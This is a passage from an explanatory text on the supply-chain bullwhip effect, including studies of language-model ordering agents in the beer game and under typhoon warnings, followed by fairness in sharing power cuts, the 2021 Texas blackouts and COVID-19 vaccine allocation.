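In week 2 the shop sells 110 units and raises its target by 10, so it orders 120. The wholesaler sees demand jump by 20 and orders 140. The factory sees a jump of 40 and makes 180. A week later the wholesaler's order drops back to 100, so the factory lowers its target by 40 and makes 60.

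When customers wanted 10% more, the factory raised output by 80% and then cut it to 40% below its starting level. From week 2 to week 5, it made 470 units and customers bought 440. The remaining 30 units were the extra stock that the three firms wanted, 10 for each. But because output swung so sharply, the factory needed overtime one week and had idle machines the next.

This example shows the effect of forecasting from orders, one of four operational causes that Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang identified in 1997. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) summarises their classic analysis. A second cause is *batching*. A shop that sells 110 units a week but orders once a month sends its wholesaler one order for 440, then none for three weeks. Price changes have a similar effect, because buyers stock up during a discount and then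 stop buying. The last cause is rationing. If a supplier fills only half of each order during a shortage, a shop that needs 50 units has a reason to order 100. The extra orders stop when the shortage ends.

People also cause the bullwhip effect by forgetting goods they have already ordered. Suppose a shop wants 10 more units in stock and deliveries take three weeks. If it orders 10 extra units each week for three weeks because the shelf still looks short, it eventually receives 30. In a controlled experiment in 1989, John Sterman found that players gave goods on order only about a third of the weight they gave to stock on hand. Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue later removed all four operational causes from a similar experiment, and the bullwhip effect remained.

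### Cisco and Nike in 2001

Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, is often used as a textbook case. In the spring of 2001 it took a charge of $2.25 billion for excess stock and purchase commitments. The company explained in its annual report that it based purchases on demand forecasts, and that a component shortage had led it to build up stocks and commit itself to buying more (Cisco, 2001). In April it had said that demand in most of 2000 "consistently exceeded our expectations". Demand then fell abruptly, and sales for the quarter to April 2001 were $4.73 billion (Cisco, 2001), 29% below the previous quarter's $6.7 billion (Cisco, 2002). The company later recovered $187 million of the charge, mainly because settlements with suppliers cost less than expected.

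Cisco's case is better evidence of what a wrong forecast costs a firm that has committed itself months ahead than of over-ordering during a shortage. Scarce parts, early commitments and a sudden reversal fit the rationing explanation well, but the annual report does not show how many customers had ordered more than they needed because equipment was scarce, and the company blamed the economy and falling investment in networks. A firm that prepares for a boom and meets a slump will have too much stock even if nobody in the supply chain amplified changes in demand.

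In 2000 Nike's planners were using new software from i2 Technologies to forecast demand and plan production. CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, a magazine article that draws on court documents from shareholders' lawsuits, reports that the forecasting and production programs stored data in different formats, could take a minute to record one entry and frequently crashed. The system ignored some orders and duplicated others. It also deleted ordering data after six to eight weeks, so planners could not look up what they had asked each factory to make. Factories in Asia received far too many orders for Air Garnett shoes and too few for Air Jordans.

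In February 2001 Nike (2001) cut its forecast of quarterly earnings from at least 50 cents a share to between 34 and 38 cents. Philip Knight, the chief executive, blamed weak American shoe sales and the shortages, excess stock and late deliveries caused by the new system. Nike's *Form 10-Q* (2001) for that quarter shows net income down 33% and American footwear revenue down 15%. It does not show how much each cause contributed, and Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit* doubted that i2 caused most of the fall.

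Nike and i2 also disagreed about who was to blame for the software problems. Bill Beecher, i2's finance chief, told the magazine CFO that Nike had not followed the standard method and had declined a template made for the clothing industry, which left a customised system under strain. He accepted that i2's consultants could have done better. Analysts suspected that Nike had fed the system poor data. Nike blamed slow, buggy software that worked badly with its other systems, and admitted that it had not trained its planners enough. It later said that it had fixed everything by the autumn of 2000 and that the business suffered no further effects. That is hard to reconcile with its own filing, in which Nike expected the disruption to affect revenue until late 2001 while it sold off the surplus shoes.

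Faulty data distorted Nike's orders, rather than a series of reasonable decisions, so the case is not a clean example of the bullwhip effect. The factories made the shoes they were asked for. A supplier that sees only orders can't tell an order based on faulty data from a real change in demand, and an agent in the supplier's place won't be able to either.

### Language models in the beer game

Management schools have taught the bullwhip effect since the 1960s with the *beer game*. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide once a week how much to order or brew. Each week, a case in stock costs 50 cents and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Shipments take two weeks, the players can't talk, and only the retailer sees how much customers order. In the standard version, customers order 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. The team tries to minimize its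 total cost.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players with language-model agents and compared them with more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. In a 20-week game, eleven student teams had an average cost of $3,207. The best arrangement of agents averaged $652, which is 80% less. Those agents ran on a very small open model, had a cap on spending and could see customers' current demand. (The text names the model as Qwen-3 4B, but the table of results lists it as Qwen2.5 3B.)

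The agents' advantage is smaller when they are compared with individual teams. A few games with very high costs raise the students' average, even though Long and colleagues had already excluded a twelfth team with a cost of $208,920. The median team spent $1,735 and the best spent $695.50. The best agents' costs were 62% lower than the median team's but only 6% lower than the best team's. GPT-5 mini, used without any help, averaged $2,142, a third below the students' average but above the median team's cost. Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which students and experienced managers played about equally well, so the use of students is probably a smaller problem than the small number of teams.

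Averages also don't show how much the agents' results vary. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week version 30 times for each of three models, with the same customers, instructions and rules every time. The last column gives the standard deviation as a share of the mean.

| Model | Mean cost | Worst run | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
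| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average over 30 runs. A company that hands its ordering to such an agent gets only one run, so its costs could be well above that average.

### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how a firm's orders vary from week to week within one game. Long and colleagues define a second kind, *agent bullwhip*, which concerns how the same firm's order in the same week varies across many repeated games. It occurs when the variance of those orders is larger for a supplier than for its customer, or when it grows over time within one firm. For example, if the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases in week 15 of three identical games, and its supplier, the wholesaler, orders 6, 8 and 10, the wholesaler's variance is four times the retailer's.

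It appeared in both forms in the repeated games. The retailer's orders differed little between runs, but the distributor's and the factory's differed a lot, and the differences grew over the weeks. They persisted even when customers wanted exactly 4 cases every week. An agent that orders slightly too much changes everyone's later stock and backlogs, and the other agents react to those changes.

In a simplified mathematical model, Long and colleagues prove that a random error in one firm's stock target makes order variance grow by at least this factor at each further step up the chain:

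Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

θ is the number of periods of demand in the firm's target, and λ is the weight of the latest order in its forecast. In the example with customer purchases of 100 and 110, θ and λ are both 1, so Γ is 5. If four firms in a row each make independent errors with a variance of 1, their orders have variances of at least 2, 12, 62 and 312, respectively. The model allows negative orders, which real firms can't place, so these numbers are only a guide to how quickly small errors can build up.

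A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 samples for each order and then with 100, but the large differences between runs remained. Voting removes occasional errors when a model usually gives the right answer, but these agents had no stable rule for ordering. They often overreacted to backlogs or neglected goods on the way, and more samples repeated the same reasoning. The votes were probably close between several quantities, since a clear winner every time would have made the runs nearly identical. Any differences that remained after voting could still grow as orders passed up the supply chain.

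### What made the agents cheaper and steadier

Long and colleagues also changed what the agents could spend, what they knew and how the instructions described their objective. These are the changes in average cost in the 20-week game, compared with the same model without help.

| Change | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Small Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each agent's spending | −39% | −25% | −41% | −3% |
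| Customers' current demand shared with all | −38% | −18% | −25% | −7% |
| Objective reworded | −44% | +22% | −15% | +70% |

A spending cap stops an agent that has run out of stock from placing an enormous order. In the 25-week game, it lowered Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22%, its worst cost by 45% and the variation between runs from 26% to 12%. But the cap was set at twice total customer demand, which was known in advance. A company would have to estimate demand, and might set the cap too high to prevent excessive orders or so low that it blocks a justified response to a real surge.

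Sharing customers' demand addresses the forecasting problem directly. If the firms in the first table had set their targets from customers' purchases rather than the orders they received, the factory's peak would have been 140 units instead of 180. However, more information did not always help. A five-week history with an analysis of volatility cut GPT-4o mini's cost by 69%, but the newer models did worse with it than with current demand alone.

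The reworded instruction replaced "minimize total costs" with a request to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, which sounds almost the same to a person. Long and colleagues describe the effect on advanced models as negligible, but their detailed results show large increases for two of the three. A more exact objective therefore does not guarantee better decisions, and anyone who changes the wording needs to test the agent again.

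The largest gains came from training. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B play groups of simulated games and reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs than the same player's decisions in the other games. They trained one model on all four positions, then had a separate copy play each. The average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, the worst run from 2,847 to 1,353 and the variation from 26% to 13%. When they instead trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

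Long and colleagues tried scoring decisions by the whole chain's cost and by the individual player's cost. The version behind these results used the individual player's cost, counted from the week of the decision to the end of the game, because it performed best. The good training therefore differed from the bad mostly in that the four positions shared one model. Long and colleagues credit the results to learning from system-wide costs, but training one model on the experience of all four positions seems to have mattered more than having each position pursue the whole chain's objective.

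### A warning that raised costs

The models in that study are now old. Joo and colleagues tested four recent models on a supply chain in which an importer receives goods from an overseas factory through a port. They told every agent to minimise the cost of the whole chain, so the experiment directly tests what a system objective achieves when each agent sees only its own stock.

On day 11 every firm receives a warning that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15 an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%, and both figures are accurate. Any closure lasts from day 17 to day 19. An order takes four days to arrive, so the importer can only build up stock before a closure by ordering on day 11 or 12.

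A good response to the warning is small. Joo and colleagues compared the agents with a simple rule that orders enough to bring stock on hand and on order back to a fixed target. Over 1,000 simulated sequences of customer demand, the rule did best when it responded to the warning by adding a buffer of half the expected shortage at the importer only. This cut the cost per run by 6.3 units, from about 600. A larger buffer at every firm raised costs, because the shop and the wholesaler used up the importer's stock just before its supply stopped.

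The language-model agents ran on the first ten of those demand sequences.

| Model | Cost above the simple rule in normal weather | Average change in cost from the warning | Sequences on which the warning raised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% | +17.0 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% | +26.3 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | +61.9 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | +169.4 | 10 of 10 |

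The warning raised the average cost of all four chains. The increase could be due to chance for Terra and Sol, but is unlikely to be for Opus and Sonnet. Sonnet's added cost was about six times what the typhoon itself cost, on average, in a chain run by the simple rule. All the models except Terra ordered roughly two to four times as much extra stock as the expected shortage justified, and the shops and wholesalers in their chains stocked up too.

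Sonnet's agents did the most damage to one another. When the update pointed towards the port and the port then closed, the wholesaler's orders emptied the importer's shelves, and the importer's backlog tripled. Sonnet gave goods on order at most 27% of the weight it gave stock on hand, less than Sterman's human players did, while the other three models gave goods on order between 47% and 90%. Sonnet placed only 27% of its extra orders on the two days when they could still help, and it kept placing extra orders while the port was closed.

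In normal weather, by contrast, none of the four chains showed a bullwhip effect on average. Their orders varied less than customer demand at every step. The agents' behaviour in normal weather was therefore a poor guide to how they would handle a warning. Joo and colleagues used one wording of the instructions, low reasoning effort and one simulated typhoon, and the ranking of the models could easily change with other settings. Their ten demand sequences are enough to detect a large loss but not a small one.

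### The same customers, a different game

In the games described so far, the players share the goal of keeping the supply chain's costs low. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) instead scored each of four companies on its own cash and the value of its goods. The agents could post public messages, but the rules banned side payments and agreements that hurt customers. Amar tested three small models in games of 12 periods, with and without a fire at the supplier's plant.

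All three amplified demand. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna did so largely by batching: they ordered nothing in 39 to 60% of their decisions and then placed large orders, although the game had no delivery charge to make batching worthwhile. A textbook ordering rule also increased the variance of demand about 41 times by the time it reached the supplier, so amplification is not unique to language models. In games without a fire, a rule that passed on each order it received caused almost no amplification.

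Amar then repeated some of the games with the same *seeds*, the numbers that fix the random sequence of customer demand. These are GPT-6 Luna's results for the games with a fire. Each result is the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

| Seed | Factory, first run | Factory, second run | Supplier, first run | Supplier, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6 | 132.6 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
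| 2 | 6.9 | 113.4 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
| 3 | 83.1 | 52.2 | 94.2 | 28.0 |

With seed 1, the supplier's figure was 17 times as high in the second run as in the first. Because variance squares the swings, that corresponds to orders swinging about four times as widely. A fire appears to multiply the factory's amplification by six in the second set of games but to make hardly any difference in the first. Three seeds and 12 periods are too few to support either conclusion.

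Part of the instability in Amar's earliest games came from failed requests to the models, which the software recorded as orders for zero units. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions. Amar corrected the records, and no requests failed in the games in the table. A similar fault could occur in a live supply chain, where a supplier that receives no order from a crashed agent may think demand has collapsed.

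### Whether one objective would cure it

A system objective corrects the mistake that North and South made about plant C, because it counts the benefit to both. It does not correct the bullwhip effect by itself. Joo and colleagues' agents had a system objective and still undersupplied their own importer, because they could not see one another's stock and did not know how to respond to a risk. An agent also needs the right information and a good ordering rule.

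Rival firms would also struggle to agree on a shared objective. A wholesaler bargains with the factory over prices and competes with other wholesalers for scarce goods, so it has good reasons to keep its costs secret. Minimizing the total cost may also require one firm to hold stock for another's benefit, which it will refuse to do unless somebody pays it. And an objective shared by every seller in a market could become that of a cartel. If it counts the firms' profits but not their customers' losses, the best plan may be to keep goods scarce. A keyword search found no side deals proposed by Amar's agents, but the game gave them no way to transfer money.

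Contracts can achieve some of the same gains while each firm keeps its own objective. If North and South each pay $250 an hour towards plant C, each is $50 better off. If North would bear three quarters of any outage, C is worth $450 to North and $150 to South, so South would reject an equal split but would agree to pay $100 if North paid the other $400. Sharing data on customers' actual purchases is another partial remedy that needs no common objective. Caps on orders can also limit the damage from any one agent.

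Handing the whole chain to a single controller would remove the guesswork between firms but create a single point of failure. Suppose each of four independent planners makes a serious mistake in one week out of 100. Some part of the chain will have a bad week about 4% of the time, but all four will fail together only once in 100 million weeks. A single planner with the same error rate will have a bad week only 1% of the time, but each one will affect every firm. Four agents built on one model may be closer to a single planner than to four independent ones, since they can misread the same warning in the same way. All three studies put the same model in every position, so they can't show whether a mixture of models would be safer.

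A single objective makes most sense where one owner bears all the costs, as with Alibaba's own stock or the island's three plants, provided that people can fall back on a simpler ordering rule when the controller fails. Where the firms are independent, total cost is more useful for evaluating the chain than as an objective for its agents. An agent that lowers its own firm's costs in a trial may have done so by shifting them to a supplier, and evaluators can detect this only by measuring the total cost.

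## Equity and who bears a shortage

A network can have a low total cost even when one group of customers bears nearly all of it. *Equity* here means how a network distributes its shortages, delays and costs.

On the island grid, suppose plant A has failed while C is off. B can supply 60 MW, so the operator has to cut 40 MW for the three hours that C takes to start. Estimates put the value of lost load at $12,000 per MWh in North and $7,000 in South. (Weighted by demand, they average $10,000, the figure in earlier examples.)

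### Four sharing rules

Under *least total cost*, the operator makes the cuts that do the least financial damage. South uses exactly 40 MW, so it loses all its power and North loses none. The damage is 40 × $7,000 = $280,000 an hour.

Under *equal shares*, every district loses the same percentage of its demand. North loses 24 MW and South 16 MW, which costs 24 × $12,000 + 16 × $7,000 = $400,000 an hour, 43% more than under least total cost. Operators usually share cuts by rotation, because they switch off whole circuits, each supplying about one neighbourhood. If the island has three circuits of 20 MW in North and two in South, the operator can switch off two at a time and change the pair every 36 minutes. Over three hours, each circuit is off for 72 minutes, whereas under least total cost South has no power for the full three hours.

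*Greatest help to the worst off* means raising the supply of whoever has least, as far as the grid allows. If "least" is measured as a percentage of demand, the result here is the same as equal shares. But if the line into South could carry only 20 MW, half of what the district needs, equal shares would hold North to half of its demand as well and leave 10 MW of B's output unused. Helping the worst off would give South 20 MW and North the other 40 MW. *Fairly Wired* (2025) concerns a version of this rule called *leximin*, which improves the position of the worst-off customer first, then the next worst-off, and so on.

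*Priority by need* puts hospitals, water pumps and people on medical equipment first, regardless of what they would pay. It doesn't specify how to divide the remaining power, so operators have to combine it with another rule. An agent told only to make "fair" cuts could justify several of these schedules.

### Alpha-fairness

A single formula, *alpha-fairness*, covers the range from least total cost to greatest help for the worst off. The operator chooses the cuts that maximise W, a sum over the districts:

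W = sum of w × x^(1 − α) ÷ (1 − α)

Here x is the fraction of a district's demand that the grid supplies, and w is the money value of supplying all of it, $720,000 an hour in North and $280,000 in South. When α is exactly 1, w × log x replaces each term, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. (The usual textbook version has no weights and uses each person's benefit in place of x.)

When a district's supply x rises slightly, the total rises by w ÷ x^α per unit of increase, where w is the money value. At α = 0 only the money value counts, which gives the lowest total cost. At α = 2, halving a district's supply quadruples the weight on restoring some of it. As α rises without limit, the worst-off district outweighs everything else.

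| α | Cut in North | Cut in South | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least total cost) | 0 MW | 40 MW | $280,000 |
| 1 | 16.8 MW | 23.2 MW | $364,000 |
| 2 | 20.2 MW | 19.8 MW | $381,000 |
| Unlimited (greatest help to the worst off, and here also equal shares) | 24 MW | 16 MW | $400,000 |

The choice of x matters as much as the choice of α. If the owners measured each district's position by the dollar value of the power it received, helping the worst off would mean sending 38 MW to South and 22 MW to North, because a megawatt is worth less in South.

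De Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026) review notions of fairness that range from strict equality to reward for merit in *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*. They point out that some fairness measures make the operator's optimization problem nonlinear, which affects where operators can use them.

### The price of fairness

Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis introduced the *price of fairness* in 2011. It is the share of total benefit that a fair rule gives up:

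price of fairness = (highest total benefit − total benefit under the fair rule) ÷ highest total benefit

The least-total-cost rule delivers power worth $720,000 an hour to the island, and the equal-shares rule delivers $600,000 worth. The price of fairness is the $120,000 difference as a share of the larger figure, or 17%. The same difference is 43% of the cost of the outage, so anyone who quotes such a percentage needs to give its base.

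*The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) describes how the three researchers also calculated the largest possible loss. If each of n groups could get the same maximum benefit when served alone, helping the worst off loses at most 1 − 4n ÷ (n + 1)² of the total benefit, which is 11% for two groups and 67% for ten. This limit describes the worst possible case rather than a typical one, and it does not apply to the island, because North's maximum is much higher than South's. But it shows that the loss could be much larger in a grid with hundreds of districts than in a two-district example.

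None of this identifies the right α. In *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) discuss how to design the "right" objective and concede that the notion of what is right "can be fairly nebulous". Whoever has the authority to choose α can use the mathematics to see the trade-off each value involves.

### Why money values favour richer districts

The $280,000 schedule depends on South's lower value of lost load. If that value was estimated by asking people what they would pay to avoid an outage, it reflects their income as well as the harm. Suppose two families live in identical flats and need heating equally badly. The richer family would pay $12 to avoid losing a kilowatt-hour, but the poorer one would pay only $7, because it would have to skip a meal to pay $12. An optimiser that uses these figures to measure harm will always cut off the poorer family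 first. Income may not explain the whole gap between North and South, since North might also have more factories.

Many economists would reply that the operator should still minimise total cost and leave compensation to a separate payment. Compared with equal shares, the cheapest schedule saves North $288,000 an hour and costs South another $168,000. If North paid South $200,000 an hour, both would be better off than under equal shares. On this view, equal shares waste $120,000 an hour that the districts could have divided between them.

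The argument is sound if someone makes the payment, but an hourly dispatch objective doesn't ensure that anyone will. The $7,000 is also what South's residents would pay to keep their power, not what they would accept for losing it. If they would ask for more than $12,000 per MWh, about 1.7 times as much, no payment can satisfy both districts. Money also can't compensate someone who dies because of the outage.

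Using one value for everybody removes the bias but does not produce equal shares. At $10,000 per MWh in both districts, every way of dividing the 40 MW of cuts costs $400,000 an hour. The split will then depend on something incidental, such as which cuts reduce losses on the lines.

### Who lost power in Texas

In February 2021 a winter storm disabled power plants across Texas, and the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered local utilities to cut demand. At the peak, more than 4 million customers had no electricity. The utilities chose which circuits to switch off and published very little about their choices, so most researchers had to measure the outages indirectly.

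*The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah, 2023) used satellite images of lights at night to identify blackouts. Shah's team compared the nights of 15 to 18 February with the previous 13 months, correcting for cloud and snow. They counted an area about 450 metres across as blacked out if it was much darker than usual, then matched the results to census areas that typically have fewer than 2,000 residents.

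In *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022) used phone activity as a substitute measure of power loss in Harris County, which includes Houston. They assumed that activity would fall where people had lost power. Grineski, Collins and colleagues (2023) surveyed residents of eight metropolitan areas by telephone for *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages*, and analysed responses from 753 households. Two reporters, Skibell and Lee (2021), obtained Austin Energy's own outage counts by ZIP code for the morning of 16 February and analysed them in *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts*.

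| Study | Race and ethnicity | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Shah | 33% of people lost power in areas with the largest minority share, against 18 to 19% in predominantly white areas | 22 to 24% in every income group; higher odds in richer areas after adjustment |
| Lee, Maron and Mostafavi | Larger and longer outages in minority areas | Larger and longer outages in low-income areas |
| Grineski and colleagues | 58.6 hours for Black householders and 34.8 for white ones, after adjustment | No significant effect |
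| Skibell and Lee | 62% and 77% of customers in two historically Black and Latino ZIP codes, 8% downtown | No significant link across the city |

The racial disparity is the better-supported finding because it appears in satellite images, phone data and survey answers, which have different weaknesses. Its size is much less certain. An early version of the satellite work, published by the Rockefeller Foundation in April 2021, gave figures of 47% and 10 to 11%, a gap of more than four to one. Better image processing reduced the estimated gap to less than two to one. The statistical effect of minority share also changed substantially when Shah's team compared areas within the same county, which suggests that part of the disparity came from which counties the outages hit.

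Results for Hispanic residents are mixed. Grineski and colleagues found no significant difference between Hispanic and white households, although they cite a county-level analysis that found severe outages concentrated in areas where more Hispanic people lived. A pattern across counties may not hold across the households within them. Their own survey included only 81 Black householders, who had to remember an outage from five months earlier, so the 24-hour gap is a rough estimate.

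The studies disagree most about income, and together they do not show that poorer areas consistently fared worse. In Shah's model, the richest areas with large minority populations had a 70 to 80% predicted chance of an outage, compared with 30 to 35% in the richest white areas. Among poor areas, race made little difference. Lee, Maron and Mostafavi found that poorer areas suffered more, but they studied one county and relied on phone activity, which also falls when residents leave home. In Austin, the poorer east side was dark while downtown was lit, but some wealthy suburbs were among the few areas where 89 to 100% of customers lost power.

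### How far hospital circuits explain the pattern

Utilities had a rule that gave priority by need. In San Antonio, the utility protected circuits that help to stabilise the grid and circuits that serve hospitals, police, fire stations and military bases. The overwhelming majority of outages fell on the remaining circuits (Texas Public Radio, March 2021). About 270 of the city's nearly 700 circuits lost power at some point, and the utility told a city committee that customers' economic class had "no bearing" on the process (Texas Public Radio, June 2021).

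A rule that spares critical facilities from power cuts can have unequal results even if it doesn't mention class or race, because it also spares everyone else on the same circuits. Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant, told Skibell and Lee that a hospital's neighbours were "essentially freeloading" and that circuits without critical facilities tended to have more low-income residents. The Texas Tribune (2021) also reported that critical facilities were less common in poor neighbourhoods.

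Suppose one of the island's five 20 MW circuits supplies a 1 MW hospital. If the operator protects that whole circuit, it has to rotate the same 40 MW of cuts among the other four. Each of those four is then off for 90 minutes of the three hours instead of 72, while the hospital's neighbours on the protected circuit keep their power throughout. If the operator could protect the hospital alone, everyone else would be off for less than one minute beyond the original 72.

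This mechanism probably explains only part of the Texas disparity. Shah's team found that a critical facility reduced an area's odds of an outage by 16%. In an area where 33% of people lost power, that reduction would lower the figure to about 29%. So even if every white area had a facility and no minority area did, facilities would account for only about 4 points of the 14- or 15-point gap. The estimate may be too low, since the team knew which areas contained a facility but not which homes shared its circuit. Among Austin ZIP codes with hospitals, some had fewer outages than average, while in others more than half of customers lost power.

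The size of the shortage made matters worse. Austin Monitor (2021) reports that Austin Energy had to cut 158 MW for six hours in a 2011 storm but more than 700 MW for three days in 2021. It had no unprotected circuits left to rotate the outages to, so the first neighbourhoods to lose power stayed dark. Oncor, the utility for Dallas, also said the cuts were too large to rotate, according to E&E News' *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts*. In the same article, Tyson Slocum of the watchdog group Public Citizen objected that rolling blackouts had no explicit equity standards.

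Smaller circuits are one remedy. KUT (2021) reported that Austin Energy was splitting circuits so that it could cut power more precisely, and had already doubled the number of circuits over ten years. Smaller circuits make a fair rule possible, but the utility still has to adopt one. They also wouldn't help with disparities caused by poorly maintained lines or the locations of failed plants, and none of these studies could separate those causes from the effects of the utilities' decisions.

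### What fairness costs in simulated grids

Researchers have built fairness into shut-off software, so far mostly in simulation. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (Fang, Wang and Ding, 2024) adapts the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, to the fraction of demand that each place loses. The index is 0 when all places lose the same fraction. On the island, it is 0 under equal shares and 1 under least total cost.

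The test used a standard model of a small grid with 518 MW of demand and only 440 MW of generation left after its largest plant failed. Every place had the same penalty price for lost load, $500,000 per MWh. Because of losses and limits on the lines, the cheapest schedule still put most of the cuts on three places, one of which lost almost all its power. Holding the index to 0.05 spread the cuts widely, raised total cost by 1.27% and increased the cuts by about 1 MW.

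That is far below the island's 43%, mainly because Fang and colleagues valued lost load equally everywhere. With equal values, sharing the cuts more evenly adds only the cost of the power lost in moving it through the network. On the island, it also shifts cuts from people whose lost load is assigned a low money value to people whose lost load is assigned a high one. The price of fairness therefore depends heavily on the values assigned to lost load in the objective, which may themselves be unfair.

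Wildfire shut-offs raise the question of who loses power repeatedly. Utilities in dry regions switch off power lines in windy weather so that the lines can't start fires. *Balancing Wildfire Risk and Power Outages through Optimized Power Shut-Offs* (2020) reports that such shut-offs affected almost a million customer accounts in California at their peak in October 2019. In *Sharing the Load*, Kody, West and Molzahn (2022) simulated ten days of high fire risk on an artificial grid of 73 nodes in the south-western United States. Their software chose which lines to switch off each day and kept a running total of the power each place had lost.

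| Rule | Demand cut over ten days | Fire risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 13.7% | 92.8% |
| Higher penalty where past cuts were larger | 14.7% | 92.5% |
| Smallest gap between the most and least affected places | 43.7% | 92.5% |

The higher penalty shared the outages more evenly with little downside. Minimising the gap gave very poor results, at least with this run's strong emphasis on fairness. Kody and colleagues suspect that the software narrowed the gap by cutting off places it could have kept supplied. That would be the same fault as leaving 10 MW of plant B unused so that North does no better than South. A designer can avoid it with a rule that never counts a customer's loss as an improvement when nobody else gains.

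Kody and colleagues caution that their test grid has unusually many generators and unusually strong connections, so fairness could involve a worse trade-off on a real grid. Giving fairness more weight produced erratic results, possibly because the software planned only one day ahead.

Fairness can go into the objective, as in Kody and colleagues' penalty, or into a constraint, as in Fang and colleagues' limit. *Fairly Extreme* (Sundar, Deka and Bent, 2023) describes both approaches for outages in extreme weather and shows that a single constraint can be enough. *Equitable Networked Microgrid Topology Reconfiguration for Wildfire Risk Mitigation* (Zhou, Zamzam and Bernstein, 2024) uses constraints to discourage shut-offs that fall disproportionately on particular blocks of customers. A constraint gives customers a clearer promise than a term in the objective does, but it can be impossible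 to meet in a severe shortage.

### Vaccine doses by population

The United States combined equal shares with priority by need when it distributed its first COVID-19 vaccines. In November 2020 the federal government decided to divide the doses among the states in proportion to their adult populations. States then chose whom to vaccinate first, and most followed federal advice to start with health workers and residents of care homes.

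The formula's main advantage was simplicity. Officials could put it into effect within weeks, and anyone could check a state's share against census figures. A governor had nothing to gain by exaggerating local need. Thousands of people were dying every day, so taking another month to negotiate a better formula could easily have done more harm than good.

But adult population is a rough proxy for need. About 21% of Maine's residents were 65 or older, compared with about 11% of Utah's, so Utah received roughly 60% more doses for each older resident. Washington, D.C. received doses for its adult residents, although many of its hospital staff commuted from Maryland and Virginia.

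The formula also didn't adjust for outbreaks. In April 2021 Michigan had the highest infection rate of any state, and its governor, Gretchen Whitmer, asked for extra doses. The White House kept to the population formula and offered staff, tests and treatments instead. Rochelle Walensky, who led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, argued that new vaccinations would take weeks to work and that Michigan should restrict activity. The delay was a good reason not to rely on vaccines alone, but it doesn't show that the same doses did as much good in states with fewer infections.

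In January 2021 the outgoing administration announced that it would favour states that vaccinated quickly and had more older residents. Rewarding speed would have reduced waste, but it could have penalised people in states with weak health services. The new administration kept the population formula. In May, when supply had overtaken demand in many places, it began to offer states that wanted more doses the ones that other states had not ordered. Power operators can't correct an allocation this way, because they can't store one district's unused electricity and send it to another district the next week.

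### When equal hours do unequal harm

An hour without power harms some households more than others, but equal shares treats it as the same loss for everyone. One household may miss an evening's television, while another has an oxygen machine that stops when its battery runs out. Harm can also jump once an outage passes a certain length. Grineski and colleagues note that food is safe for about four hours in a refrigerator and one to two days in a freezer.

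Rotation helps with such thresholds. If the oxygen machine's battery lasts two hours, the patient can get through two separate 36-minute outages, but not South's three-hour blackout. A constant value per megawatt-hour does not capture this difference, which is one of the best arguments for sharing. In an outage that lasts days with no rotation, as in Texas, equal hours without power would not protect the patient.

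An obvious way to share a shortage more fairly is to give extra weight to vulnerable places. *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty* (2025) does this for power shut-offs that prevent wildfires, using a social vulnerability index that combines measures such as poverty, age and disability. National figures give a reason for doing so. *Spatiotemporal distribution of power outages with climate events and social vulnerability* counts 17,484 outages of at least eight hours from 2018 to 2020, and finds counties in Arkansas, Louisiana and Michigan where frequent long outages coincide with high vulnerability and heavy use of medical equipment.

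The evidence that such weights identify the people an outage will harm is weaker than it may seem. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations* examined Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, in 2018. Even one-hour outages were associated with more hospital admissions for heart and lung problems. The researchers expected a larger effect in some groups but found no difference by age, sex or eligibility for Medicaid, the scheme for people on low incomes. Admission rates after outages were lower in counties where more people used electrical medical equipment.

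An oxygen patient may still be in danger in a blackout despite this finding. County averages can hide what happens to individuals, people who use such equipment may prepare better, and hospital figures leave out those who die at home. Almost everyone in the study was old or disabled, so it could not compare them with healthy younger adults. The finding is still evidence against using a district's average vulnerability to judge who will be hurt. The person in most danger could live in North even if South has the higher index.

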